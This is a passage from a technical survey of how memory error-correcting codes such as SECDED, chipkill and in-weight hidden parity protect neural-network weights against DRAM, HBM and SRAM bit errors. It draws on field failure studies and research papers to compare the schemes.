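Persistent faults have a similar effect. If a codeword contains one permanently bad bit, SECDED must use its only correction on that bit whenever it reads wrong. A flip in any of the other 71 bits then causes an uncorrectable error. At the same BER, the chance of such a flip is 7.1 × 10⁻⁸, which is 28 million times the chance of an uncorrectable error in a healthy codeword.

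### Faults that damage many bits at once

A DRAM chip arranges its cells in banks, each a grid of rows and columns. To read data, the chip switches on a row through a wire called a wordline, and the cells in that row put their contents on vertical wires called bitlines. The number of wrong bits a fault leaves in one codeword depends on which of these parts has failed.

A weak cell damages one bit. A bad bitline can damage one bit in each of thousands of rows, but SECDED can repair all of these errors because different rows hold different codewords. A fault in the wordline circuitry is much harder for the code to correct because it affects neighboring bits in the same row, which the processor reads together. Ko and colleagues note that sub-wordline drivers in HBM3 run at raised voltage to limit leakage, which makes them more likely to wear out.

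HBM adds other weak points. Tiny solder bumps and vertical wires in the silicon connect its layers, and the stack runs hot. On-die codes cannot repair errors on those wires or on the shared data lines that lead to them.

Ko and colleagues tested accuracy using a mix of faults from a 2025 field study of DDR5, chosen to represent what remains after on-die correction. The shares below are calculated from the rates they list.

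| Fault | Share of faults | Average wrong bits | Share of all wrong bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 10% | 1 | 1% |
| Two adjacent bits | 13% | 2 | 2% |
| Up to 16 neighboring bits | 24% | 8 | 18% |
| Up to 32 neighboring bits | 54% | 16 | 79% |

Large faults dominate this mix partly because the on-die code has removed most of the small ones. The mix only roughly represents GPU memory, because HBM3's stronger on-die code would also repair the 16-bit faults.

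*Twin ECC* (Bae, Chung and colleagues, 2023) describes how a failed chip in a server module can put four wrong bits in every codeword, because the conventional layout takes four consecutive bits of each 72-bit word from the same chip. The paper's design uses interleaving, which distributes neighboring bits across chips and codewords so that one dense fault becomes several sparse ones. Interleaving helps less on a GPU, because leaving at most one bit of a 32-bit burst in each codeword would require spreading the burst over 32 codewords, and a 32-byte read normally contains only one codeword.

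### Memory at low voltage

Engineers sometimes lower the voltage of on-chip SRAM to save energy, because switching a circuit takes energy roughly proportional to the square of the voltage. An SRAM cell holds its bit in a loop of transistors that reinforce one another. Manufacturing makes these transistors slightly different, and a lower voltage leaves less margin for the differences. The weakest cells fail first, and more fail as the voltage drops further.

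If the weak cells lie at random positions, the formula for independent errors applies. The highest rate that Wen and colleagues list for SRAM at reduced voltage is 10⁻⁷. At that rate, a 50-megabyte cache has about 40 wrong bits, and the chance that any two share a codeword is below 0.02%. At 10⁻⁴, about 160 of its 6.25 million codewords would contain two or more wrong bits. A modest voltage reduction therefore leaves errors sparse enough for SECDED to handle. Errors become dense only when engineers lower the voltage so far that a noticeable fraction of cells fail.

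### How encryption spreads an error

Some servers encrypt their main memory so that other users of the same machine cannot read it. Ponader and colleagues consider the AES-XTS method, which Intel uses for this purpose. It works on blocks of 128 bits. For each block, the hardware derives a mask T from the block's address and computes

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where P is the original data (the plaintext), C is what the memory stores (the ciphertext), E is AES encryption with a secret key, and ⊕ combines two blocks by inverting each bit of one wherever the other has a 1. To read the data, the hardware applies the decryption function D:

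P = D(C ⊕ T) ⊕ T

If one bit of C flips, one bit of D's input changes. AES makes every output bit depend on every input bit, so each of the 128 bits of P then has about a 50% chance of being wrong. One flip in the ciphertext becomes about 64 in the plaintext. The damage stops at the edge of the block, because the hardware decrypts each block separately. (In counter mode, another way to use AES, decryption only combines the ciphertext with a stream of random-looking bits, so one flip stays one flip.)

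In a neural network, 128 bits hold eight BF16 weights, and the error turns all eight into effectively random bit patterns. A random BF16 pattern has a 109/256 (43%) chance of having an exponent field of 147 or higher, which makes the weight infinity, NaN or a number with magnitude above a million. The chance that this happens to at least one of the eight weights is 99%.

The memory's error-correcting code still acts before decryption, since the check bits cover the ciphertext. SECDED repairs a single flipped bit, and the data then decrypts correctly. Encryption therefore doesn't produce more uncorrectable errors, but it makes any error that the code misses far more harmful. In a system without a code, it turns every flip into a dense error.

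### What data centers have recorded

Reliability engineers measure fault rates in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. A fault is a physical defect or disturbance, and a single fault can cause many errors because the processor may read the same location repeatedly.

*Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (Beigi, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the best figures for DDR4, with total fault rates of 72 and 96 FIT per chip for two manufacturers. About 77% of the faults affected a single bit, and about 23% affected several. The single-bit share is higher than first published because a bug in decoding logged addresses had made some single-bit faults look like two-bit ones. Only 39% of the faults in one manufacturer's chips and 28% in the other's were probably transient. The rest were intermittent or permanent, which leaves the affected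 codewords exposed to a second error.

Beigi and colleagues estimate that faults SECDED cannot correct occur at 17 FIT per chip for one manufacturer and 23 for the other, or about once every 5,000 to 6,600 years per chip. A fleet with a million chips would have one roughly every two days. These rates equal the total fault rate minus the single-bit rate, so the estimate evidently counts every multi-bit fault as uncorrectable. It may be too high, since SECDED can correct a fault that damages many bits if only one is in each codeword. With chipkill, the estimated rate of uncorrectable faults confined to a single chip is zero.

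Low-power memory for phones and cars appears to have a similar mix. Buch (2023) assigns roughly 70% of the expected failure rate of a 64-gigabit LPDDR5x chip to single-bit errors and 30% to multi-bit and addressing errors, although these are shares of a safety budget, not counts from the field. In an addressing error, the memory returns data from the wrong location. The check bits may still match that data, and then an ordinary code cannot detect the error.

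HBM has a worse error record than DDR4, but how much worse depends heavily on what researchers count. *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports 466 million correctable errors in more than 60,000 HBM2 chips (each a stack of memory layers) in nineteen data centers over 27 months. Ko and colleagues convert this to 35 errors per device per month, about 500 times the 0.07 they cite for DDR4 in ByteDance's servers.

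But only 808 of those HBM2 chips, or 1.3%, had any correctable errors. The 466 million errors came from 10,817 memory locations, an average of about 43,000 per location. The figure of 35 per month mostly reflects how often processors reread the same damaged locations, and Ko and colleagues caution that HBM's higher bandwidth inflates the error count from a permanent fault.

The same data can test the independence assumption. If errors were independent, uncorrectable errors would occur only when two ordinary ones fell in the same word by chance. Even if each chip stored just one gigabyte, the fleet would have contained 7.5 trillion 64-bit words. Scattering 10,817 errors among them at random would produce about 0.000008 words with two errors. Wu and colleagues found 2,192 locations with uncorrectable errors serious enough to require immediate action, far more than chance can explain.

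*Cordial* (Gu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows the same thing in the timing of errors, using data from more than 80,000 HBM stacks in Huawei clusters that train language models. Of 5,209 memory rows with serious uncorrectable errors, 4,980 (96%) had shown no earlier error of any kind. If dense errors built up one bit at a time, most of those rows should have produced a correctable error first. Some early errors may have gone unnoticed because nothing read the row in time, but 96% is too large a share for that to explain. The share was smaller for whole stacks, with 246 of the 421 affected stacks (58%) failing without warning.

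Gu and colleagues also found that errors clustered in neighboring rows in 78% of affected banks. This helps operators decide which rows to take out of use, but neighboring rows hold different codewords, so it is little help in estimating how many bits were wrong in any one codeword. Most field studies don't include that number. Hardware logs record that an error was uncorrectable, but under SECDED an uncorrectable error could involve two wrong bits or thirty.

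The figure closest to a current large training run comes second-hand from Ko and colleagues. They report that Meta attributed 72 unexpected interruptions to uncorrectable HBM3 errors during 54 days of training the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 GPUs. That is one every 18 hours for the cluster, or one every 34 years per GPU. At the same rate, a server with eight GPUs would have one about every four years, and a cluster of 100,000 would have one every three hours.

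Ko and colleagues report a large improvement from HBM2 to HBM3, from 5,600 FIT per device to 90. The two figures are hard to compare because the HBM2 figure matches Wu and colleagues' data only if one includes 49,297 errors found by routine background scans, which could count the same fault many times. Counting only the 3,334 errors that required action gives about 350 FIT per layer of the stack, and counting each of the 229 chips with such errors once gives about 24. Depending on the count, HBM3 looks sixty times better than HBM2, four times better or nearly four times worse.

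HBM manufacturers and users treat its error rate as a practical problem. Phoronix's *Linux 6.9 Adding AMD MI300 Row Retirement Support For Problematic HBM Memory* quotes patch notes for AMD's MI300 processors that describe the memory as having a "relatively higher error rate". According to the notes, technicians cannot replace this memory separately as they can a server memory module.

### Do the codes fall short?

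The case that memory codes are not enough for neural networks has three premises:

- Some codewords receive more errors than their code can repair.
- A code strong enough to repair them would cost too much.
- The errors that remain do serious harm.

Errors can still overload codewords even though hardware has improved. HBM3's on-die code repairs 16-bit faults that once reached the processor, but it cannot repair a 32-bit burst from a failed sub-wordline driver. Gu and colleagues call such failures a primary cause of HBM errors. Meta's GPUs had both HBM3 and a code on the processor, and they still had 72 uncorrectable errors, although such events are very rare for any single GPU.

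Future memory may also lack on-die correction. *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier* (Xie, Ul Haq et al., 2025) proposes removing it from HBM for AI to make the memory cheaper. The memory controller would handle all faults instead, using long Reed-Solomon codewords for repair and short checksums for detection.

Whether stronger codes add too much overhead depends on the memory. Beigi and colleagues estimate that chipkill eliminates uncorrectable single-chip faults in DDR4 servers, and many operators accept its overhead. Chipkill is hard to use in HBM because it needs codewords that span many chips, whereas Ko and colleagues model a full-chip fault in GPU memory as one that corrupts every bit of the block. Codes that correct more scattered bits are larger and slower to decode. Bae and colleagues put decoding at 10 clock cycles for a three-bit code and 3 for a one-bit code. With 16 check bits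 per block, a GPU cannot exactly repair a 32-bit burst, no matter how long decoding takes.

The claim about harm is the most doubtful of the three, because detection works well. When a GPU reports an error, the operator can restart the job from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state), and no wrong value enters the model. SECDED misses about 0.4% of large random errors. If all 72 of Meta's errors were of that kind, we would expect about 0.3 more to have gone undetected, or about one every six months of training on 16,384 GPUs. A code used only for detection would miss far fewer.

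An error that slips through can be very damaging. A 32-bit burst covers two BF16 weights, and if each bit has an even chance of flipping, there is a 67% chance that at least one weight becomes infinity, NaN or a number above a million in magnitude. Ko and colleagues found that the accuracy of their Llama models varied more from run to run with clustered faults than with single flips, probably because bursts hit exponent bits more often.

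Such simulations may exaggerate the danger from DRAM cells that lose their charge. Bae and colleagues explain that this loss usually changes a bit from 1 to 0. In an exponent, that shrinks the value. But some regions of a chip use a charge to represent 0, and faults in wiring and other circuits can flip bits in both directions.

For most users, the harm is lost time. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (2024), a study of the Summit supercomputer, found that double-bit errors were rare but always ended the job and could waste thousands of node-hours (a node is one of the machine's computers). Newer GPUs limit the damage. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of A100 and H100 GPUs in the Delta supercomputer, concluded that recovery features on the A100 generation reduced the impact of double-bit errors 71% of the time. Only four GPUs had errors that escaped containment, and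 one of them produced 99% of those errors.

The time lost to restarts grows with the size of the cluster. If each restart wastes half an hour, a training run loses 2.8% of its time with one interruption every 18 hours, and 17% with one every three hours, which is the rate for 100,000 GPUs. A company that runs a finished model on a single eight-GPU server would have to reload the weights only about once every four years, which is too rare to justify redesigning the memory.

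The argument is strongest for very large training runs and for systems that can't stop and restart, such as a network that controls a moving vehicle. It also applies to memory with a weak code or none, and to memory that engineers run at high error rates to save energy or money. Finally, it applies to attackers, because fault statistics can't predict which bits they will choose.

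## Protecting the bits and layers that matter most

Ordinary memory codes protect every bit equally, although most flips in a neural network do almost no harm. Unequal error protection gives some bits a stronger code than others and may leave some with no code. The designer has to decide which bits the check bits should protect.

A bit's significance is how much flipping it changes the stored number, which a designer can calculate from the number format alone. The model's sensitivity to a bit is how much the flip changes the output, which usually takes an experiment to find out. The two often agree, but not for the second-highest exponent bit of a BF16 weight. Flipping that bit changes the weight by a factor of 2⁶⁴, but the bit is almost always 1, so the flip shrinks the weight, which networks usually tolerate.

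### Measuring sensitivity

The usual way to rank layers or bit planes by sensitivity is to score the intact network, then inject errors into one layer or plane at a time and score the network again each time. Mubarik and colleagues added the same small amount of random noise to one layer at a time. In Llama-3 8B, the noise multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 12.5 when added to the most robust layer and by about 175,000 when added to the most sensitive one.

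*Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (2023) takes the opposite approach, exposing the whole network to errors, protecting one component perfectly and measuring how much accuracy returns. The two methods can give different results. Suppose errors in each of two layers independently ruin 90% of runs. With both layers exposed, 1% of runs survive. Protecting one layer raises this to only 10%, but protecting both raises it to 100%. A designer therefore needs to test combinations of protected layers as well as single ones.

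Large networks have too many bits to test individually, so researchers take random samples. To estimate a failure rate f to within a margin e, they need about

n = z² f(1 − f)/e²

flips, where z is 2.58 for 99% confidence. In the worst case, f = 50%, a margin of one percentage point takes about 16,600 flips, and lower failure rates take fewer. The number of bits in the network hardly matters. Bhaduri, Taheri and colleagues report that a few thousand samples were enough for this margin in vision transformers of any size, up to 10,700 times cheaper than testing every bit. But such a sample gives only the average for the group it came from. Ranking twenty layers takes twenty samples, and ranking individual weights takes some way to extrapolate.

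### The same check bits on fewer planes

GPUs usually store 16 check bits for every 256 data bits, which hold sixteen BF16 weights. With that many check bits, a code that covers all the data bits can correct one error. A BCH code can correct two if it covers only the sign and exponent bits, and three if it covers only the top exponent bit of each weight. The table compares these options for independent flips at a BER of 0.1%.

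| Bits covered | Data bits in the code | Errors corrected | Chance that a top exponent bit stays wrong | Average wrong data bits outside the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 256 | 1 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Sign and exponent | 144 | 2 | 0.02% | 0.11 |
| Top exponent bit | 16 | 3 | 0.000003% | 0.24 |

When a code protects fewer bits, fewer errors fall inside the codeword. The decoder also has fewer possible error patterns to tell apart, so the same syndromes can identify patterns with more flipped bits.

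Errors in bits the code does not cover are neither corrected nor detected, whereas SECDED over the whole block would at least detect a double error. The narrowest code also leaves seven exponent bits in every weight unprotected, and flips in the lower exponent bits severely damaged a small Llama model at a BER of only 10⁻⁸. How narrow the coverage can be depends on which errors the network tolerates.

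### Optimizing accuracy instead of the error count

In *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks*, Huang, Siegel and Jiang (2020) proposed maximizing the network's accuracy for a given amount of redundancy, whereas conventional codes aim to leave as few wrong bits as possible. Their method chooses a mask for each layer that specifies which bit positions the code covers in every weight in that layer.

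They used reinforcement learning to find the masks, since errors in different layers interact. A program proposes a mask for each layer in turn, flips the unprotected bits at random and measures the network's accuracy. Its reward is that accuracy minus a penalty for missing the redundancy target. It repeats this until the results stop improving.

The test used ResNet-18 on small photographs at a BER of 1%, a rate at which SECDED would fail in one codeword out of six. The weights were in FP32, and the BCH code could correct 115 errors among 8,191 bits. Protecting every weight bit with this code would have added 21.9% to storage. Protecting the same number of leading bits in every layer kept accuracy high with 4.5% added storage, and the learned masks needed 3.9%, which is 14.3% less. The masks protected about 5.7 bits per weight instead of 6.6. Most of the saving therefore came from leaving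 the other 25 or so bits unprotected, and the learning algorithm added a modest improvement.

The learned masks often skipped the second- and third-highest exponent bits, which are nearly always 1, and covered lower ones instead. When Huang, Siegel and Jiang compared the two selections, errors in the bits chosen only by the learned masks sharply reduced accuracy, while errors in the bits chosen only by the leading-bits rule made little difference. In 8-bit fixed-point weights, where a bit's significance is a better guide to its importance, protecting the leading bits worked about as well as using the learned masks.

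### Protecting only the critical weights

A designer can also choose individual weights to protect, as Traiola, Kritikakou and Sentieys (2023) did in *A machine-learning-guided framework for fault-tolerant DNNs*. They flipped random weight bits in ResNet-18 and in LeNet-5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They made an average of 2.1 million flips for each version of ResNet-18. In the strictest setting, a flip counted as critical if it lowered accuracy by more than 0.5%. They trained a classifier on the results to predict which untested bits were critical, using features such as the layer, the bit position and the sign of the weight. They then added a Hamming code to each critical weight and stored a one-bit label for every weight showing whether it had one.

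The ResNet-18 results depend heavily on the number format. All percentages except those in the last column are relative to the size of the weights.

| Format | Check bits for critical weights | Labels | Total | Saving compared with coding every weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 13.5% | 3.1% | 16.6% | 11% |
| 32-bit fixed-point | 1.7% | 3.1% | 4.8% | 74% |
| 16-bit fixed-point | 2.7% | 6.3% | 8.9% | 71% |
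| 8-bit fixed-point | 2.5% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 70% |

The largest saving was 79%, for LeNet-5 in 32-bit fixed-point, and the average over all eight cases was 61%. The baseline for these savings has a high storage overhead because it gives each weight its own code, which adds 18.75% to the size of 32-bit weights and 50% to 8-bit ones. Ordinary SECDED protects every 64-bit word and adds 12.5%, less than the selective scheme adds in FP32 or 8-bit fixed-point, although a separate code per weight can correct more errors when they are scattered. The totals also leave out any check bits needed to protect the labels.

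FP32 gained little because its critical bits were spread over most of the weights. Only 8.4% of bits were critical, but the storage figures imply that about 72% of the weights were protected by a code. Protecting the same bit positions in every weight makes more sense in floating point, where nearly every weight has a few critical bits, while protecting selected weights suits fixed-point formats, where few weights have any.

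The classifier can also miss critical bits. In 8-bit LeNet-5, only about 0.3% of bits were critical, and a standard version of the classifier missed roughly two-thirds of them despite an excellent overall score. A version adjusted for rare classes missed almost none, but wrongly marked 6% of all bits as critical. Marking too many bits is safer than missing critical ones because it only wastes storage.

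A stronger code also covers less of a model, because it needs more check bits. *SANAI* (2026) stores check bits in spare bits of the weights. With a code that corrects 12 errors per codeword, it can protect at most about 48% of the model, which is enough for the 20 to 40% that the method assigns to fragile layers. With a code that corrects 18 errors, the limit would fall below that range.

Selective protection can work without check bits. *SAVE* (2025) identifies vulnerable bits and gives computations that use them priority in reliable memory. The processor checks for errors in the background. Vision, robotics and decision-making models stayed accurate in tests with about 4,000 bit flips, and the method slowed them by less than 9%.

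### One exponent bit, stored three times

In *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers*, Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues (2026) protect just one bit of each weight. Their method, MSET (Most Significant Exponent Triplication), overwrites the two lowest mantissa bits with copies of the top exponent bit. Before the network runs, software compares the three copies and restores the majority value. The method uses no extra memory and takes little extra time.

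The tests used two small image classifiers, ViT-tiny and DeiT-tiny, in FP32 and FP16. Without protection, accuracy fell drastically at bit error rates as low as 10⁻⁸. SECDED kept accuracy high up to 10⁻⁵, and MSET kept the models usable up to 3 × 10⁻⁵. Using both extended the range to 10⁻⁴.

A rough calculation explains why protecting only the top exponent bit of each weight works better than protecting every bit with SECDED. The FP32 models have about 5.7 million weights. With 64-bit memory words and a BER of 3 × 10⁻⁵, about 6.5 codewords contain errors that SECDED cannot correct, which leaves an average of 0.36 top exponent bits wrong. MSET gets a weight's top exponent bit wrong only if at least two of its three copies flip, which has a probability of about 3p², where p is the BER. This leaves an average of 0.015 top exponent bits wrong, about 24 times fewer than SECDED. MSET also leaves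 about 5,000 other bits wrong, but the network can tolerate them.

It can do so because the top exponent bit of almost every weight is 0. As long as that bit stays 0, the weight remains below 2 in magnitude, however many other bits flip. MSET therefore prevents the enormous values that ruin most runs, even when it returns the wrong weight.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to SECDED because the researchers measured only average accuracy. In a real system, SECDED would report most double errors, and the operator could reload the weights. MSET gives no warning about errors in the other bits. The tests also covered only image classifiers with a few million weights. A model with a thousand times as many weights would have a thousand times as many unrepaired top exponent bits at the same BER.

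Ahmadilivani and colleagues also describe an earlier method by Ahsaei and Raji (2025). It sets the top three exponent bits to 011, the pattern that nearly all trained weights already have, so those bits need no copies. It duplicates the next three bits and sets them to zero when the copies disagree, which can introduce new errors.

### Unequal protection in inference memory

Mubarik and colleagues designed an unequal code for the on-chip memory that holds activations and partial sums during inference. It relies on how many low mantissa bits could go unprotected in all of their models: four in BF16, six in FP16 and 15 in FP32. These limits come from the image generators. In FP16, the language models tolerated errors in at least nine low bits, and the vision classifiers in at least ten. Quality can fall abruptly beyond a model's limit. When the researchers flipped the same bit in 1% of Llama-3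 8B's FP16 values, perplexity was 7.0 for one bit position and 98.6 for the next.

The code divides each value into three parts. It corrects single-bit errors and detects double-bit errors (SECDED) in the sign and exponent bits, only corrects single-bit errors in the upper mantissa bits, and leaves the lowest bits unprotected. Eight BF16 values share one codeword with eight check bits.

The design uses syndromes that SECDED leaves free. In the version of SECDED it builds on, single-bit errors produce syndromes with an odd number of 1s, and double errors produce syndromes with an even number. The new code assigns some of the even syndromes to single errors in the upper mantissa. It therefore needs eight check bits for 128 data bits, where SECDED needs nine, and its encoding and decoding circuits are 27.8% smaller. The researchers also report savings of 37.5 to 62.5%, but these figures are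 the share of bits left unprotected, so the memory saved is far smaller.

The drawback is that two errors among the sign and exponent bits can now look like one mantissa error. The decoder then changes a correct mantissa bit and leaves both serious errors in place without warning. In BF16, 16 of the 127 available even syndromes are in use, so this would happen to about one in eight such double errors if their syndromes were evenly spread. The problem matters most when one bit is permanently stuck, because a single new flip can then cause it. Adding one more check bit removes the ambiguity.

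A particle strike can flip two or three neighboring cells at once. Mubarik and colleagues repeated their tests with such errors and found that each additional flipped bit reduced the number of bits that could safely go unprotected by at most one. In BF16, that number fell from four to three for two-bit errors and to two for three-bit errors. The damage depends mainly on the highest bit affected, so an error does more harm only if it extends past the unprotected bits into more significant ones.

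Bit-plane interleaving makes these errors easier to correct. It stores bits from the same position in different values side by side so that, with the right layout, neighboring cells belong to different codewords. In a simulated memory, conventional SECDED corrected 52% of two-bit strikes, 28% of three-bit strikes and 2% of eight-bit strikes, while the interleaved layout corrected all of them. Interleaving deep enough for three-bit strikes took 85% of the circuit area of a code that corrects any two errors, and that code corrected only 52% of three-bit strikes.

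*UniCASE* (2026) handles adjacent errors by changing the number format as well as the code. It compresses values into 16 bits that keep the most critical information, then protects those bits selectively. With one, two or three adjacent errors, its classification accuracy was comparable to a conventional code's, and it used fewer check bits and up to 30% less encoding and decoding logic.

Mubarik and colleagues keep full protection for weights because the network reuses a wrong weight for every input. In one of their tests, sign-bit errors in BF16 weights raised Llama-3 8B's perplexity to about 130,000. They also rule out their method for values stored in FP8 and FP4, the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, because these have too few mantissa bits to leave any unprotected. The method therefore helps little with storing compressed models, although the partial sums those models produce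 still use wider formats.

### Large bursts, misleading tests and high error rates

Selective codes do much less for large bursts than for scattered flips. A 32-bit burst across two BF16 weights covers 18 sign and exponent bits. If each has a 50% chance of flipping, the two-error code in the earlier table can correct them all only 0.07% of the time. Repairing any aligned group of 18 bits would take at least 36 check bits, which is fewer than the 64 needed for the full burst but more than twice the usual GPU budget. The code that covers only top exponent bits does better, because the burst contains just two of them. If its check bits are intact, it restores both and keeps the two weights below 2 in magnitude, though their values are still wrong.

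Ko and colleagues argue that protecting only "important" bits is fragile in floating-point networks, because flipping a sign or exponent bit can change a value by more than its own magnitude, and flipping the top mantissa bit can change it by half. Their own measurements weaken the point about the mantissa, where flips did no significant harm below a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵. They are right that many bits are important, because the exponent alone takes up half of every BF16 value. They propose encoding the approximate range of each value instead of its individual bits.

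Interleaving can also make an uncorrected burst worse. A 32-bit burst that would have damaged two weights could instead hit the top exponent bit of 32 weights. Interleaving is safe only if the code can repair all of them.

The reliability of a ranking depends on the tests used to produce it. Bit-plane rankings are fairly stable because they depend mostly on the number format. When Mubarik and colleagues changed the datasets, the sample sizes and the place where they injected errors, the number of unprotected bits each model tolerated changed by at most one. The choice of models mattered more. A designer who tested only vision classifiers might leave ten bits of FP16 unprotected, but two of the image generators tolerated only six.

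Layer rankings depend more on the test than bit rankings do. The large differences between layers in Llama-3 8B were measured with random noise, which does far less damage than bit flips of equal variance, so flips might produce a different order. The test data can also miss important weights. In the mixture-of-experts model that Huang, Di and Li tested, many experts were idle on the two test sets. A ranking based on those sets would classify these experts as safe to leave unprotected, although the model might need them for other inputs.

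The choice of metric can mislead in the same way. Mubarik and colleagues tested two language models by injecting double errors that their error-correcting code might mishandle. Average scores on a multiple-choice test changed by only about 0.001, but scores on a programming test fell more. Multiple-choice questions can hide damage because the model only has to rank the right option first, whereas one wrong token can break a program.

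At high error rates, errors in the unprotected bits begin to matter too. Even if all four unprotected bits of a BF16 value are wrong, the value changes by less than 12%, so the effect should be gradual. With a BER of 1% in the unprotected bits, Llama-3 8B's perplexity rose only from 5.366 to 5.367. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was less tolerant. At a BER of 0.1% in the unprotected bits, its signal-to-noise ratio fell from about 33 to 30 decibels, and it fell further at higher error rates. One reason may be that the BF16 hardware design leaves five bits unprotected, one more than this model's measured limit.

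Integer formats can leave fewer bits unprotected. If a code covers only the top three planes of an INT8 weight, flips in the other five add an average squared error of 341p, where p is the BER and error is measured in quantization steps. Rounding adds about 1/12, so the two errors are equal at a BER of about 0.024%. At 1%, flips add about 40 times as much squared error as rounding, and the root-mean-square error from flips is nearly two steps. Many networks could probably tolerate an error of this size, but it is no longer negligible.

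The code that protects the important bits fails abruptly once errors exceed the number it can correct. The BCH code that Huang, Siegel and Jiang used can correct 115 errors per codeword. At a BER of 1%, a codeword contains 82 errors on average, so the code almost always succeeds. At 1.5%, the average is 123, so most codewords fail and errors remain in the important bits.

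## Storing check bits inside the values themselves

Hidden parity means check bits stored in bits that the data can spare. It lets a designer add a code, or strengthen an existing one, without using extra memory. "Hidden" refers only to how the check bits are stored. An attacker who can read the memory and knows the layout can read them too, so hidden parity alone does not provide secrecy.

The saving can be worthwhile. A model with eight billion INT8 weights fills 8 gigabytes, and SECDED would add another gigabyte of check bits.

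A check bit can replace a bit that other bits already determine, such as a leading zero of a small number. The decoder reads the check bit and then restores the original bit exactly. A check bit can also replace a bit that hardly matters, such as the lowest mantissa bit of a weight. Low-value bits that hold hidden parity are called carrier bits, and overwriting them permanently loses a little precision.

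### The empty half of a processor word

*Stealth ECC* uses leading zeros in ordinary server memory. Programs often keep a small number in a 64-bit word, which leaves the upper 32 bits at zero. The researchers found that 47.4% of the words in DRAM were half empty in this way, averaged over a range of processor workloads. A server module stores 72 bits per word, and the memory controller handles the words in pairs:

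1. It checks whether the upper half of each word is zero.
2. If a word is half empty, the controller drops the 32 zeros and encodes the other 32 bits with a BCH code that corrects three errors. The codeword has 51 bits, including 19 check bits, so 21 of the 72 bits remain free.
3. It fills those 21 bits with flags. Seven of them record whether the pair contains any half-empty word, and 14 record which word it is, or whether both are.
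4. If only one word of the pair is half empty, the full word gets ordinary SECDED. If both are full, there are no zeros to hold a flag. The controller then covers all 128 data bits with a single SECDED code, which takes nine check bits instead of 16 and frees seven for the flag.
5. It spreads the bits over the module's 18 chips.

The flags need their own protection, because a wrong flag would make the decoder apply the wrong code. The seven-bit flag is either all zeros or all ones, and the decoder takes the majority value, so it still reads the flag correctly after up to three flips. The 14-bit flag contains zero, seven or 14 ones and also tolerates up to three flips.

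The last step matters when a whole chip fails. In the conventional layout, a failed chip can put four errors into a codeword, and this code can correct only three. *Stealth ECC* instead sends bit 0 to chip 0, bit 1 to chip 1 and so on, and returns to chip 0 with bit 18. Each chip then holds bits 18 positions apart, such as 0, 18, 36 and 54. The codeword occupies bits 0 to 50, so no chip holds more than three codeword bits, and the code can repair the loss of any one chip.

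In simulations of seven years of operation with 19 processor workloads, the scheme lowered the probability of a system failure by 47.9% on average compared with SECDED. It slowed programs by 0.9%, because decoding took nine clock cycles instead of three. A simpler version that kept a one-error code and ignored errors in the empty halves lowered failures by 22.6%, so nearly half of the improvement came from ignoring those errors rather than from the stronger code.

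Bae and colleagues, some of whom were on the first team, fill the empty space with copies of data instead of check bits. In their processor workloads, 30.6% of words were entirely zero and 16.8% were half empty. The decoder combines the original and the copy with a bitwise OR, which restores a lost 1 if either version still has it. This suits DRAM cells, which mostly fail by losing charge. When every simulated error changed a 1 to a 0, failures fell by 64.8%. When a fifth of the errors changed a 0 to a 1, the reduction shrank to 49.5%.

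### Packed words have no empty half

A 64-bit word of network weights holds eight INT8 values or four BF16 values. Its upper 32 bits are all zero only if the four INT8 weights or two BF16 weights stored there are all exactly zero. Small values don't guarantee this, since −1 is 11111111 in two's complement.

If 10% of INT8 weights are zero and they lie at random positions, only one word in 10,000 has an empty upper half. *Stealth ECC* needs about 2.3% of words to be half empty before it beats SECDED, which would require 39% of the weights to be zero. With no half-empty words, it is 2.2% less reliable than SECDED because pairs of full words must share one code. We can therefore infer little from the 47.9% figure about a GPU full of weights.

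Pruning sets unimportant weights to zero. If it zeroes 90% of a network's weights at random positions, the upper halves of about 66% of memory words are empty. But an operator who prunes that heavily would probably store only the remaining weights, which fills the words again. For ordinary dense weights, the spare bits have to come from inside each value.

### One parity bit and a weight set to zero

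The simplest scheme, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2017, gives each 16-bit weight a single check bit. Later papers call this method Weight Nulling, and *SANAI* lists it among the schemes that keep their parity inside the weight. The lowest bit of a 16-bit fixed-range weight is worth only 1/65,536 of the range, so using it for parity will hardly affect the network.

Parity cannot locate the flipped bit, so the decoder sets a damaged weight to zero instead of repairing it. This changes the weight by only its own magnitude, whereas a flip in the top bit would have changed it by half the full range.

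The parity check misses an even number of flips in the same weight. If flips are independent, the decoder zeroes 1.6% of 16-bit weights and leaves 0.012% wrong without detection at a BER of 0.1%. At 1%, the figures are 14% and 1%. At 6%, they are 44% and 19%, and most networks would probably fail.

In *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025) give every weight its own SECDED code, which corrects single errors, and set the weight to zero when the code detects two. Their check bits take extra storage instead of being hidden inside the weights. On a small digit-recognition network with 16-bit weights, they report accuracy more than 300% higher than with SECDED alone at a bit error rate of 10%, with 47.5% more circuit area.

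The baseline for that gain was probably close to guessing, which scores 10% on ten digits. At this BER, about 38% of the 22-bit codewords contain three or more errors, which SECDED is not guaranteed to detect. Some of the tests avoided this problem by allowing at most two flips per weight.

### The bit that small weights do not need

*In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (Guan, Ning and colleagues, 2019) fits a full SECDED code into INT8 weights. In each of the nine image classifiers tested, at most about 0.2% of the weights had a magnitude of 64 or more. For a weight between −64 and 63, bit 6 always equals the sign bit, bit 7, as in 00000101 (5) and 11111101 (−3). Bit 6 can therefore hold a check bit, and the decoder can restore its original value by copying the sign bit.

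SECDED over a 64-bit codeword uses seven check bits and leaves 57 bits for data. In a block of eight weights, seven store a check bit in bit 6 and data in their other seven bits, while the eighth stores data in all eight bits, for a total of 7 × 7 + 8 = 57 data bits. The hardware can use an ordinary SECDED decoder. It only needs different wiring to collect the check bits and a final step that copies the sign bit into bit 6 of those seven weights.

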